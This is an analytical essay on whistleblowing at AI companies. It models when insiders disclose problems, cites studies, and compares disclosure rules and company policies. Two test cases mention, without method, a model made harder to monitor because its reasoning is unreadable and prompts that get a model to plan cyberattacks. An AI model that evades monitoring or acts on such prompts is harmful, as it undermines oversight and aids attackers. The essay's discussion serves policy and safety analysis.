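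### When a few insiders have little to lose

Suppose two of the ten insiders face no cost, perhaps because they have sold their shares and accepted jobs elsewhere, while the other eight face a cost of 3. The chance of a harmful disclosure is then 29%, and the chance of a warranted one is 98%. Both figures would be almost the same if the other eight never spoke.

This result counts against the view that AI companies are hiding many serious problems. Heavy pressure on most of the staff does little to keep a problem secret if it doesn't reach a couple of people who know about the problem. The result would also explain how a few departing employees could reveal so much.

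However, the two have to be among the ten who know. If 5% of a company's staff face no cost, there is a 60% chance that a group of ten insiders includes none of them. Averaged over all possible groups of ten, a warranted disclosure happens 48% of the time and a harmful one 8%. This is much better than the 21% chance of a warranted disclosure when everyone faces a cost of 3, but about half of warranted disclosures still don't happen. A larger group of insiders is more likely to include someone with little to lose, so problems known to hundreds of people should usually come out, while those known to three often won't.

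Relying on a few people who are free to disclose also works worse than imposing a moderate cost on everyone. With two free insiders, harmful disclosures are more than 20 times as common as when all ten face a cost of 2.

### When the punishment depends on the content

A company may punish some disclosures more than others. Suppose it mostly overlooks careless technical remarks but goes after anyone who embarrasses it, so that the speaker's penalty is 1 for a harmful disclosure and 3 for a warranted one. Each then happens 21% of the time, so the public gets as many harmful disclosures as warranted ones. This happens even though the average penalty is 2, which looked fairly good in the first table.

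If the penalties are reversed, so that a harmful disclosure carries a penalty of 3 and a warranted one a penalty of 1, the chances are under 0.1% and 99.9%. The average penalty is still 2, so the average matters much less than which kind of disclosure is penalized more. Companies have an interest in punishing both, because a leaked model design helps competitors and news of a skipped test damages their reputation. The law could raise the penalty for harmful disclosures relative to warranted ones by protecting reports of danger and leaving trade secrets enforceable.

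Threats of retaliation probably suppress warranted disclosures more than mistaken ones. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) studies a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate if the authorities step in. If officials act whenever they receive a tip, the wrongdoer can infer from their arrival that somebody talked, and he can aim his threats accordingly. Someone with nothing to hide has less reason to make such threats.

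Colleagues can also make disclosure harder. Ercole's *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models a hospital as a game between a whistleblower, managers and the whistleblower's colleagues. Colleagues who confirm a report have to give evidence, which exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. When the problem is systemic, almost all of them face this risk, so those who privately believe the report stay quiet. Someone who helped write the release notes for the untested model would have the same worry about confirming that the test was missing. In Ercole's model, protecting the whistleblower's job can lead to more reports without making managers accept more of them. Ercole doesn't test this theoretical result with data.

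### Waiting for somebody else

In the formula, each insider decides as if nobody else could speak. But if she thinks a colleague will probably speak, she may prefer to let the colleague make the sacrifice. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice.

Call the benefit b and the cost k, with k smaller than b. Someone who was sure that another person would act would do nothing, and someone who was sure that nobody else would act would do it herself. If everybody reasons in the same way, the only stable outcome is that each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting gives a person b − k for certain. Waiting gives her b, unless all N − 1 of the others wait too. These are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is k/b. It follows that the chance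 that nobody acts is

(k/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If the cost is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25% in a group of two and 46% in a group of ten. A lone person always acts, because she has nobody to wait for. In the group of ten, each person acts only about 7% of the time.

For a warranted disclosure with V = 1 and a personal cost of 0.5, the earlier formula for the curse gives a chance of silence of less than one in 100,000, while the volunteer's dilemma gives 46%. A group can stay silent even when the cost isn't high, as long as each member thinks someone else will disclose.

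Anonymity may not solve this. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when people volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to act. But the game probably overstates how often large groups fail, since the rates in the seizure experiment implied that five listeners would do about as well as one.

The cost of speaking, c, may also depend on how many people speak. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) models people who would join a large public group but not a small one, because retaliation against each of them weakens as the group grows. A single c is therefore too low for the first person to speak and too high for those who follow. When the disclosure is about a missing test, one report to the right official might be enough, so the first person's cost matters most.

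Waiting and fear both make a colleague's silence less informative. Suppose the researcher initially thinks V is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and her nine colleagues have said nothing. If speaking had no cost, their silence should make her almost certain that disclosure would do harm, since all nine are unlikely to have missed a good reason to speak. If each of them faces a cost of 3, their silence may reflect financial worries, and it should raise her estimate that disclosure is harmful only from 50% to 55%.

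### Whether retaliation works as a filter

A defender of tough employers could accept most of this and still argue that retaliation is a useful filter, because someone who risks her career to give a warning probably believes it, while people who are only slightly worried will keep quiet. The model partly supports this. If opportunities for harmful and warranted disclosure are equally common and speaking carries no penalty, only 55% of the disclosures that ten insiders make are warranted. With a penalty of 2, 98% are warranted.

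This assumes that everybody faces the same cost and judges equally well. The cost varies a great deal between people, for reasons that may have little to do with their judgement. For example, a careful insider might have a typical error of 0.5 and a careless one a typical error of 2. One of the two has a lot to lose and faces a cost of 3, while the other faces none.

| | Harmful disclosure | Warranted disclosure |
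|---|---|---|
| The careful insider has a lot to lose | 31% | 69% |
| The careless insider has a lot to lose | 5% | 98% |

The people and the losses are the same in both rows. Under retaliation, the person who speaks up is the one who can withstand it, which helps the public only if she also has better judgement.

At AI companies, the threat of losing a job or equity could silence people with good judgement more than others, or less. Long-serving staff often have the most equity, and they may know the systems best. An employee on a work visa has more to lose than a citizen in the same job, and there is no reason to think her judgement is worse. However, a well-known researcher can find another job quickly, and she may be well known because her judgement is good.

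A high cost also favours people who make large errors, because they are more likely to form an estimate that exceeds it. If one of the ten insiders has a typical error of 2 rather than 1, and all of them face a cost of 2, the chance of a harmful disclosure rises from 1% to 8%. So the filter selects partly for overconfidence, which is the problem the curse describes.

### Evidence for and against the filter

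*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in Hamburg on protecting whistleblowers from dismissal. In each round, an employer could break a rule for profit at the expense of a third party, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. In one version, anyone who sent a report was protected from dismissal. Some employees were productive, which gave the employer a financial reason to keep them, and others were unproductive.

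| Reported by | After misbehaviour, unprotected | After misbehaviour, protected | No misbehaviour, unprotected | No misbehaviour, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees | 64% | 89% | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees | 76% | 97% | 23% | 81% |

Protection brought out more true reports and many more false ones. Prosecutors apparently responded by investigating a smaller share of reports, 65% with protection compared with 93% without it. Multiplying the average reporting and investigation rates suggests that when an employer with a productive employee broke the rule, an investigation followed about 66% of the time without protection and 60% with it, so the extra reports did not lead to more detection.

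The best reply to the criticism of the filter is that reports that are easy to make can become so common that the people who receive them stop paying attention, even to accurate warnings. The experiment gives this some support, although Mechtenberg and colleagues found in further versions that false reports could not fully explain why prosecutors responded less. Field evidence also indicates that weaker cases are screened out when reporting is riskier. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) found that the selectivity of sexual harassment charges rose by more than 30% after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance programme, which roughly means that people were filing only stronger cases.

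Neither result is quite about mistaken disclosure. The laboratory employees knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so their false reports were deliberate, and unproductive employees could save their jobs by making them. An honest researcher who misjudges the importance of a missing test makes a different kind of error. In North Carolina, a weaker case may have been harder to prove rather than mistaken. Dahl and Knepper were testing whether lower benefits gave victims a reason to stay silent.

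The unemployment-benefit study described earlier tests more directly which complaints fear suppresses. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that higher benefits also led to more violations and penalties, and that the effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. An undated seminar abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law fully preventing job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%, and concluded that the additional tips had merit. So at least some of the complaints that fear had suppressed were accurate, though the abstracts don't give the share that were inaccurate.

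Even if mistaken disclosures need a filter, it doesn't have to be retaliation. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule that may have side effects. She should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Disclosure to a competent official works similarly. Suppose the official's staff reject 90% of harmful reports and, by mistake, 10% of warranted ones. If the ten insiders lose nothing by speaking, 8% of harmful disclosures and 90% of warranted ones get through. A personal loss of 3 for speaking stops nearly all the harmful disclosures, but also four-fifths of the warranted ones.

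Armstrong thought the curse would matter most where no such safeguards exist, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example. He is still right about public posts of dangerous methods, since nobody can check them before attackers read them. The filter argument is strongest for such posts, but a rule that punished only them would serve the same purpose without deterring anyone from writing to a regulator.

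### What would have to be measured

The results depend on a few quantities that AI companies or outside researchers could measure, at least roughly:

- **How many people know.** Access logs would show how many employees had opened a test record. This is probably the easiest number to get, and the useful level of cost changes a lot between three insiders and ten.
- **How well they judge, and how far their errors coincide.** A company could give 50 employees an old internal problem whose consequences are now clear, ask each of them separately whether disclosure would have helped, and compare the answers with what happened. Doing this for several problems would show whether the same employees were often wrong or whether nearly everyone was wrong about the same cases.
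- **What speaking costs different people, and for which information.** An anonymous survey could ask what chance of dismissal employees expect after each kind of disclosure, and how much of their own money they would give up to make it. The spread of answers matters as well as the average, because a few people with little to lose can change the result. People may overstate how much they would sacrifice, as they do when they say that they would report misconduct.
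- **How recipients respond.** If a regulator ignores half of the accurate reports it gets, lowering the cost of speaking will achieve less than the model implies.
- **How common harmful opportunities are, compared with warranted ones.** This may be the hardest number to find, but the answer is less sensitive to it than one might expect. If harmful opportunities were about 12 times as common as warranted ones of the same size, the best cost for ten independent insiders would rise only to about 2. For a cost of 3 to be the best choice, harmful opportunities would have to be about 330 times as common.

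## Choosing disclosure rules for staff and companies

The researcher who found the missing test has to decide before anyone measures how well insiders judge or how often disclosure does harm. A company that writes rules for her is in the same position. Both can start from three rough guesses:

- p, the probability that her concern is right
- B, the benefit to the public if she discloses it and is right
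- H, the harm if she discloses it and is wrong

The expected benefit of disclosure is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. On what she knows, disclosure is warranted when the benefit is larger, which means when

p > H / (B + H).

With B = 10 and H = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. She should then report the missing test even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that no sound substitute existed.

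If speaking also means she loses 8 in the same units, whether or not she is right, she will speak only if p is above (2 + 8)/12, or 83%. If her estimate is between 17% and 83%, the public would want to hear from her, but she will probably keep quiet. If she would lose 10, she won't speak even if she is certain.

In the last section's example, a competent official checked reports for error, rejecting 90% of harmful ones and, by mistake, 10% of warranted ones. The table shows how sure an employee has to be before disclosing, with and without such a reviewer.

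| | No personal cost | Personal cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| She discloses directly | 17% | 83% |
| A reviewer checks the disclosure first | 2% | 89% |

If an employee can't be punished for reporting, adding a reviewer lowers how sure she must be before she reports to 2%, because the reviewer would catch most of her mistakes. If she can be punished, adding a reviewer makes her slightly more reluctant, since she would risk her job for a report that the reviewer may wrongly reject. So a company that builds an excellent review process but still punishes people who use it may get fewer reports than before. A good disclosure rule keeps the review and prevents retaliation against employees who report.

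The 2% threshold is too low in practice because reading reports takes time. If each report took the reviewer 0.5 units of effort, the threshold would be about 8%.

### Four rules and who defends them

**Confidentiality by default.** Staff keep everything non-public to themselves unless the company or the law lets them share it. Most companies work this way. OpenAI lets staff raise concerns but forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected reports, citing the importance of its technology for American national security. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic did publicly endorse SB 53, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

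A rule against disclosing any confidential information is easy to follow, because employees don't have to judge how much a fact matters, and it protects secrets that nobody can take back once they are out. The main objection is that it covers far too much. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI engineer William Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information, which can mean anything non-public. He imagines a company whose managers tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Under the rule, an employee couldn't repeat this outside the company, although it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

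**The principle of conformity.** Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that a person who could act alone should do only what the group would approve. The best argument for this is that groups can judge accurately. In the last section's model, if the ten insiders voted and at least six had to agree, they would approve a harmful disclosure about 0.2% of the time and a warranted one about 99% of the time. No level of personal loss from disclosing gives results nearly as good.

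But the calculation assumes that the voters are honest and make independent mistakes. If each feared that the company could trace her vote, and weighed a personal loss of 3, hardly any disclosure would get six votes. The researcher usually can't hold a vote, so she has to imagine one, relying mostly on her colleagues' silence as evidence of what they think.

Under **step-by-step escalation**, an employee starts with her manager or an internal channel, goes to a regulator if that fails, and goes public only as a last resort. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to begin with normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible. Each step gives someone better informed a chance to correct a mistake before it spreads.

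Critics of the rule object that its first step reveals to the company who is worried. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most people report internally first, as about 75% of the agency's successful whistleblowers did. If the same share held for all whistleblowers, those who started internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. That ratio is rough because the two percentages come from different groups, but a higher rate is plausible because an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about.

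**Free criticism with narrowly defined secrets.** Staff may say anything about the company's handling of risk except a short list of real secrets. Saunders defends this rule, arguing that airing small concerns openly is healthier for a company than a cover-up that becomes a bigger story, and that employees' praise means little if they can't also criticize the company in public.

Somebody has to decide what counts as a secret, and that person is usually the one who wants to speak, so the unilateralist's curse applies again. A competitor may also be able to combine several facts that each look harmless alone.

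### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a mixture of escalation and free criticism in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

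1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
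4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go public.

The effect of a disclosure rule depends heavily on who decides that a company's internal process has failed. In Saunders' example, the process clearly fails because the company promises a response within 30 days and the employee hears nothing. She then talks to a reporter, revealing as few confidential details as possible. His example doesn't cover a company that replies on day 29 that it has looked into the matter and disagrees. The employee may think the reply is a cover-up, and the company may be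 right. A rule could send such disagreements to someone independent and treat the process as failed only if the company refuses or ignores the result.

In response to the letter, OpenAI's spokesperson said that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the company's anonymous hotline, according to AIWI. Google did not comment.

Supporters of whistleblowers disagree about the fourth principle too. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, notes that international good practice protects going public in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction. It doesn't recommend this protection for American law because it would be unprecedented there. That objection concerns what a legislature might pass, and a company could still promise the protection in a contract.

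### Four test cases

The values of B and H below are invented, but they show how much the bar depends on what an employee discloses and to whom. The last column adds a personal cost of only 1.

| Case | B | H | Bar | Bar with a personal cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaver criticises the safety culture, without confidential facts | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 100% |
| An employee tells a regulator that the company broke a safety commitment | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 14% |
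| An employee tells a reporter that a new model is harder to monitor | 10 | 2 | 17% | 25% |
| The same, with the technique that makes it so | 10 | 20 | 67% | 70% |
| An employee releases technical details that others could misuse | 10 | 200 | 95% | 96% |

A personal penalty raises the bar for disclosure by the size of the penalty divided by B + H, so it matters most when the stakes are smallest. The same small penalty silences the leaver completely but makes almost no difference to someone determined to publish dangerous details. General intimidation is therefore poorly targeted, even if the company only wants to protect its most dangerous secrets.

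The four rules treat the cases like this:

| | Leaver's opinion | Report to a regulator | Reporter, harder to monitor | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality by default | Allowed, unless the contract also bans criticism | Allowed where the law protects it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Conformity | Only if most colleagues would agree | Only if most colleagues would agree | Probably not | No |
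| Escalation | Internal steps first | Allowed, perhaps after an internal report | Last resort | Officials only |
| Free criticism, narrow secrets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without the technique | Forbidden |
| Greater worry | Silence | Silence | Close | Error |

Free criticism is the best rule for a departing employee's opinion. Readers know it is an opinion and can weigh it against what other former staff say, so a mistaken one does little harm. The principle of conformity fits badly, because an unusual view is useful to the public partly for being unusual. If only one member of a ten-person safety team thinks the team's work is a sham, outsiders still gain from hearing her reasons.

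Speaking out doesn't always hurt a career. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there. Saunders and another signatory later joined Anthropic. But these researchers are sought after, and less established people who leave may have more reason to worry.

If the researcher writes to California's Attorney General about the missing test, she is reporting to a regulator, and the official who reads her report is already a check on her judgement. Asking her to defer to her colleagues as well would do little more to prevent errors and would make her much more likely to stay silent.

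The best rule probably recommends that an employee raise a concern with her manager before reporting it to an official, but leaves the choice to her. The manager may already have the answer, and a short conversation could save the official weeks of work. But if she asks and then reports, the company will have a good idea who did it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies apparently follow this rule, since the Future of Life Institute gave both companies full marks for telling staff about outside channels and their right to use them without reporting internally first.

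The low bar also depends on officials understanding the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical expertise or ready access to it. Without it, a warranted report may achieve nothing, and agencies may take months to clear up a mistaken one.

**The reporter and the model that is harder to monitor.** The article about OpenAI's Astra model resembles this case. Under Saunders' categories, the fact that people can no longer read a model's reasoning is confidential but not a trade secret, while the design that makes it unreadable is a trade secret. The table gives a bar of 17% for disclosing the fact alone and 67% for disclosing it with the technique.

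In practice, safety problems are hard to disclose without revealing something useful to competitors. An employee can fairly safely say that a model is harder to monitor, but saying that it is more powerful because it is harder to monitor gives competitors a lead, even if the employee reveals nothing about the design. A reporter will ask why the company made the model harder to monitor, and the employee can't control what the article includes.

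Conformity is most useful in this case because hundreds of employees may know, any of them can act, and nobody can withdraw the story once it is out. An employee considering disclosure should at least ask a colleague who understands the technology whether the sentence she plans to disclose would help a rival. Escalation is also useful, since a board member or an outside evaluator could press the company without telling its competitors. However, making a model harder to monitor may break no law, so a regulator may have no power to act. If the board also does nothing, the employee may have no step left before going to the press.

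Widely known facts tend to come out anyway, so a company or legislature with limited attention should give priority to protecting people like the researcher, who know things few others do.

The formula makes disclosing technical details look safer than it is, because it assumes that disclosure does harm only if the employee is wrong. If she publishes prompts that make a model plan cyberattacks, and she is right that they work, attackers can use them. B may then be negative, in which case no amount of confidence justifies publishing them.

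She loses very little by leaving the details out. If she tells an official or evaluator that the model can do this, and hands over the prompts privately, the people who can act have everything they need. Similarly, people who find security holes in software often tell the maker first, allow time for a repair and publish later. A company can deny a warning that comes without proof, but Saunders reasonably suggests that a credible independent organisation could announce that it has received serious concerns and that the company isn't behaving responsibly, without giving the details.

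Error is the greater worry in this case, and it makes sense for companies to keep enforceable secrecy agreements and real penalties for it.

### Equity and contracts

The simplest way for a company to reduce the personal risk of speaking out is to promise in the equity agreement that criticism won't affect equity. A promise made only in a policy is weaker because the company can usually rewrite a policy on its own. AIWI raised a related concern in its review of OpenAI's reporting policy, that the policy's protections against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

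A useful guarantee would cover every route to the money that OpenAI's old documents left open:

- The company will not cancel or reclaim vested equity because of anything the holder says.
- Former employees can sell in each tender offer on the same terms as each other, whether or not they have criticised the company.
- The company will not use a power to buy people out against critics.
- If the company dismisses someone soon after she raises a concern, it will set aside her unvested equity until an independent reviewer has looked at the reasons.

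The last promise is the most unusual and would help the researcher most, since she has $2 million in unvested equity. If the reviewer sided with the employee in two of ten such disputes a year, the company would pay out about $4 million in equity, a tiny amount compared with what OpenAI spent buying shares from its staff in 2026. Some poor performers would raise a concern just to get the review, but they would gain nothing if the company had documented their poor work.

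Contracts need the same treatment. A company that drops a ban on criticism only for new hires leaves it in force for the people who have been there longest and know the most. Google's assurance that it won't enforce the old clause against people who leave is weaker than an amendment, as described earlier. A company could send everyone who ever signed such a clause a short signed amendment that permanently deletes it and leaves them free to say they had signed it.

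Google's case also shows why staff should look at contracts and not only at policies. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 9 out of 10 for stating clearly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. The score relied on material up to 3 June 2026, including Google's answers to a survey. Yet the lifetime ban that came to light in October had no such exemption. Both can be true if the policy includes the exemption and an old contract doesn't, but a frightened employee will probably believe the contract.

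### Which companies have published a policy

By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026, according to AIWI. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on breaches of its safety framework. Google's concessions in October and November 2026 concerned contracts, not its reporting policy.

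The other seven disclose less:

- Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, and gave the Future of Life Institute further details privately.
- Meta publishes its harassment policy, but its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available only to the people it covers. It told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for reporting AI risks.
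- xAI has described its protections in general terms.
- Mistral says that it has a formal policy but doesn't publish it.
- Alibaba mentions whistleblower rules in its code of ethics.
- The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

When AIWI campaigned in 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

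The institute also scored the quality of each system on 29 items, from 0 to 10, using standards such as the EU's whistleblower directive.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checking that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
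| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI got 1.0 overall, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute counted survey answers as well as public documents, which is how Google scored about the same as Anthropic without publishing a policy. It also gave zero wherever it had no information, so a zero may mean secrecy rather than a missing protection.

The leading companies have different gaps. Anthropic was the only one of the nine with full marks for letting an investigator and an anonymous reporter write to each other, which allows the investigator to ask questions when a report is vague. It scored zero on committing to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, and zero on offering a separate route for complaints about senior executives. AIWI found that Anthropic's reports go to the executive responsible for its safety framework, and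 reports about him go to the company's president. OpenAI got full marks for both deadlines and zero for anonymous two-way contact.

AIWI also found it unclear how separate OpenAI's system is from its lawyers, human resources staff and executives. Transformer had criticised the earlier policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company. OpenAI has written that its Security team is among the teams that handle reports of possible violations. In 2026 security staff questioned three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, so an employee might reasonably hesitate to file a report that the same department could read.

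A company's good policy is only weak evidence that it is good to people who speak up. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, for enforcing its non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. These findings predate OpenAI's October dismissals.

### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

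OpenAI's zero scores included one for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. Anthropic and Google scored 10 on that item. Four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute largely about contact with an outside safety body.

The three asked OpenAI for clear rules, and thezvi called the quality of those rules a key early test of the company. A page or two would be enough to list the topics that staff may discuss freely, those that need permission and those that are off limits. It could also name the approved messaging tools and someone who must answer questions within a day, and promise that nobody will lose their job for an honest mistake they report themselves. That promise would have settled at least one of the arguments in October, since Wang says she reported her own access to an executive's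 email.

Laws can help to a limited extent. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect "duty speech", the warnings people give as part of their normal work. Otherwise an employer could argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job and so wasn't a whistleblower.

No one will trust written rules if the company enforces them selectively. thezvi argues that OpenAI can show it welcomes dialogue with outsiders only through signals that would be hard to fake. For instance, a company could promote someone who had embarrassed it by telling an evaluator about a problem.

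### Anonymous channels

The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, so that staff don't have to take the company's word for it. Saunders's bad example is a hotline to one board member, who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep an embarrassing concern quiet. In his good example, a report goes at the same time to every director, to a regulator if the matter is relevant to it, and to a government body with technical expertise, so that no single recipient can suppress it.

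Ganz and Koch recommend that the board, not executives or company lawyers, run the internal channel, and that staff be able to write to the board directly.

An anonymous channel alone would do little to protect the researcher, because so few people know about the missing test. The company could hide her in a larger group by having an outside firm ask everyone with access to safety records a monthly question, such as whether they have seen a required test left undone. Nobody would then have to raise a concern unprompted, and a reply would not stand out. The survey would also come close to the honest vote that the principle of conformity needs.

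### Signs that a change has failed

A company that has made these changes can't judge whether they work from the number of reports alone. More reports after a reform usually mean that people trust the channel, though a board member may read them as a sign that the company is getting worse. The number of reports is easier to interpret alongside the number of leaks.

| | Few leaks to the press | Many leaks to the press |
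|---|---|---|
| Many internal reports | The channel probably works | Staff use the channel, but the company doesn't act |
| Few internal reports | Little is wrong, or people are afraid | Staff don't trust the channel |

A fall in both leaks and internal reports is the result to worry about, because it can mean either that staff have fewer concerns or that a frightening dismissal has silenced them. Executives could mistake this silence for calm, but an anonymous survey can distinguish the two. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average can hide a team in which nobody feels safe, so the company should also compare departments that are large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

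Other signs are more specific:

- **Reporters get no answer.** Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing, and they point to the EU's deadlines of seven days for an acknowledgement and three months for feedback. A company that regularly misses its own deadlines is teaching its staff not to bother.
- **Almost every report is anonymous.** AIWI treats the share of anonymous reports as a measure of trust. It may rise for a while after a company introduces a better anonymous channel, so the trend over several years matters more than the first figure.
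- **Staff only say nice things.** Saunders describes a company that invites employees to post about its safety work, "warts and all", and quietly reprimands those who are negative. If a thousand employees post for a year and none of them mentions a problem, the invitation isn't sincere or nobody believes it.
- **Evaluators hear less.** If METR's staff inside a company get fewer questions and fewer unprompted remarks from employees after a new rule, the rule has probably frightened people, whatever its wording.
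- **Old terms keep turning up.** A former employee who discovers a lifetime ban two years after the company claimed to have dropped it has found a contract that nobody amended.
- **Someone suffers for speaking.** The institute looks for no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. If assessors believe the three dismissed researchers, OpenAI can't meet that standard before October 2028.

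A reform can also make disclosure too easy. If protected disclosures start to include model designs or working attack methods, the definition of a secret is too loose. If reviewers used to confirm nearly half of the reports they investigated, as is typical of company hotlines, and now confirm one in ten, staff may be reporting every suspicion, and officials may stop reading carefully. In either case, the company should tighten its checks by improving its guidance, hiring more reviewers or sending technical material only to people able to handle it. If it instead makes reporting riskier for staff, it will mostly lose the reports with the smallest stakes and barely deter people determined to publish attack methods.
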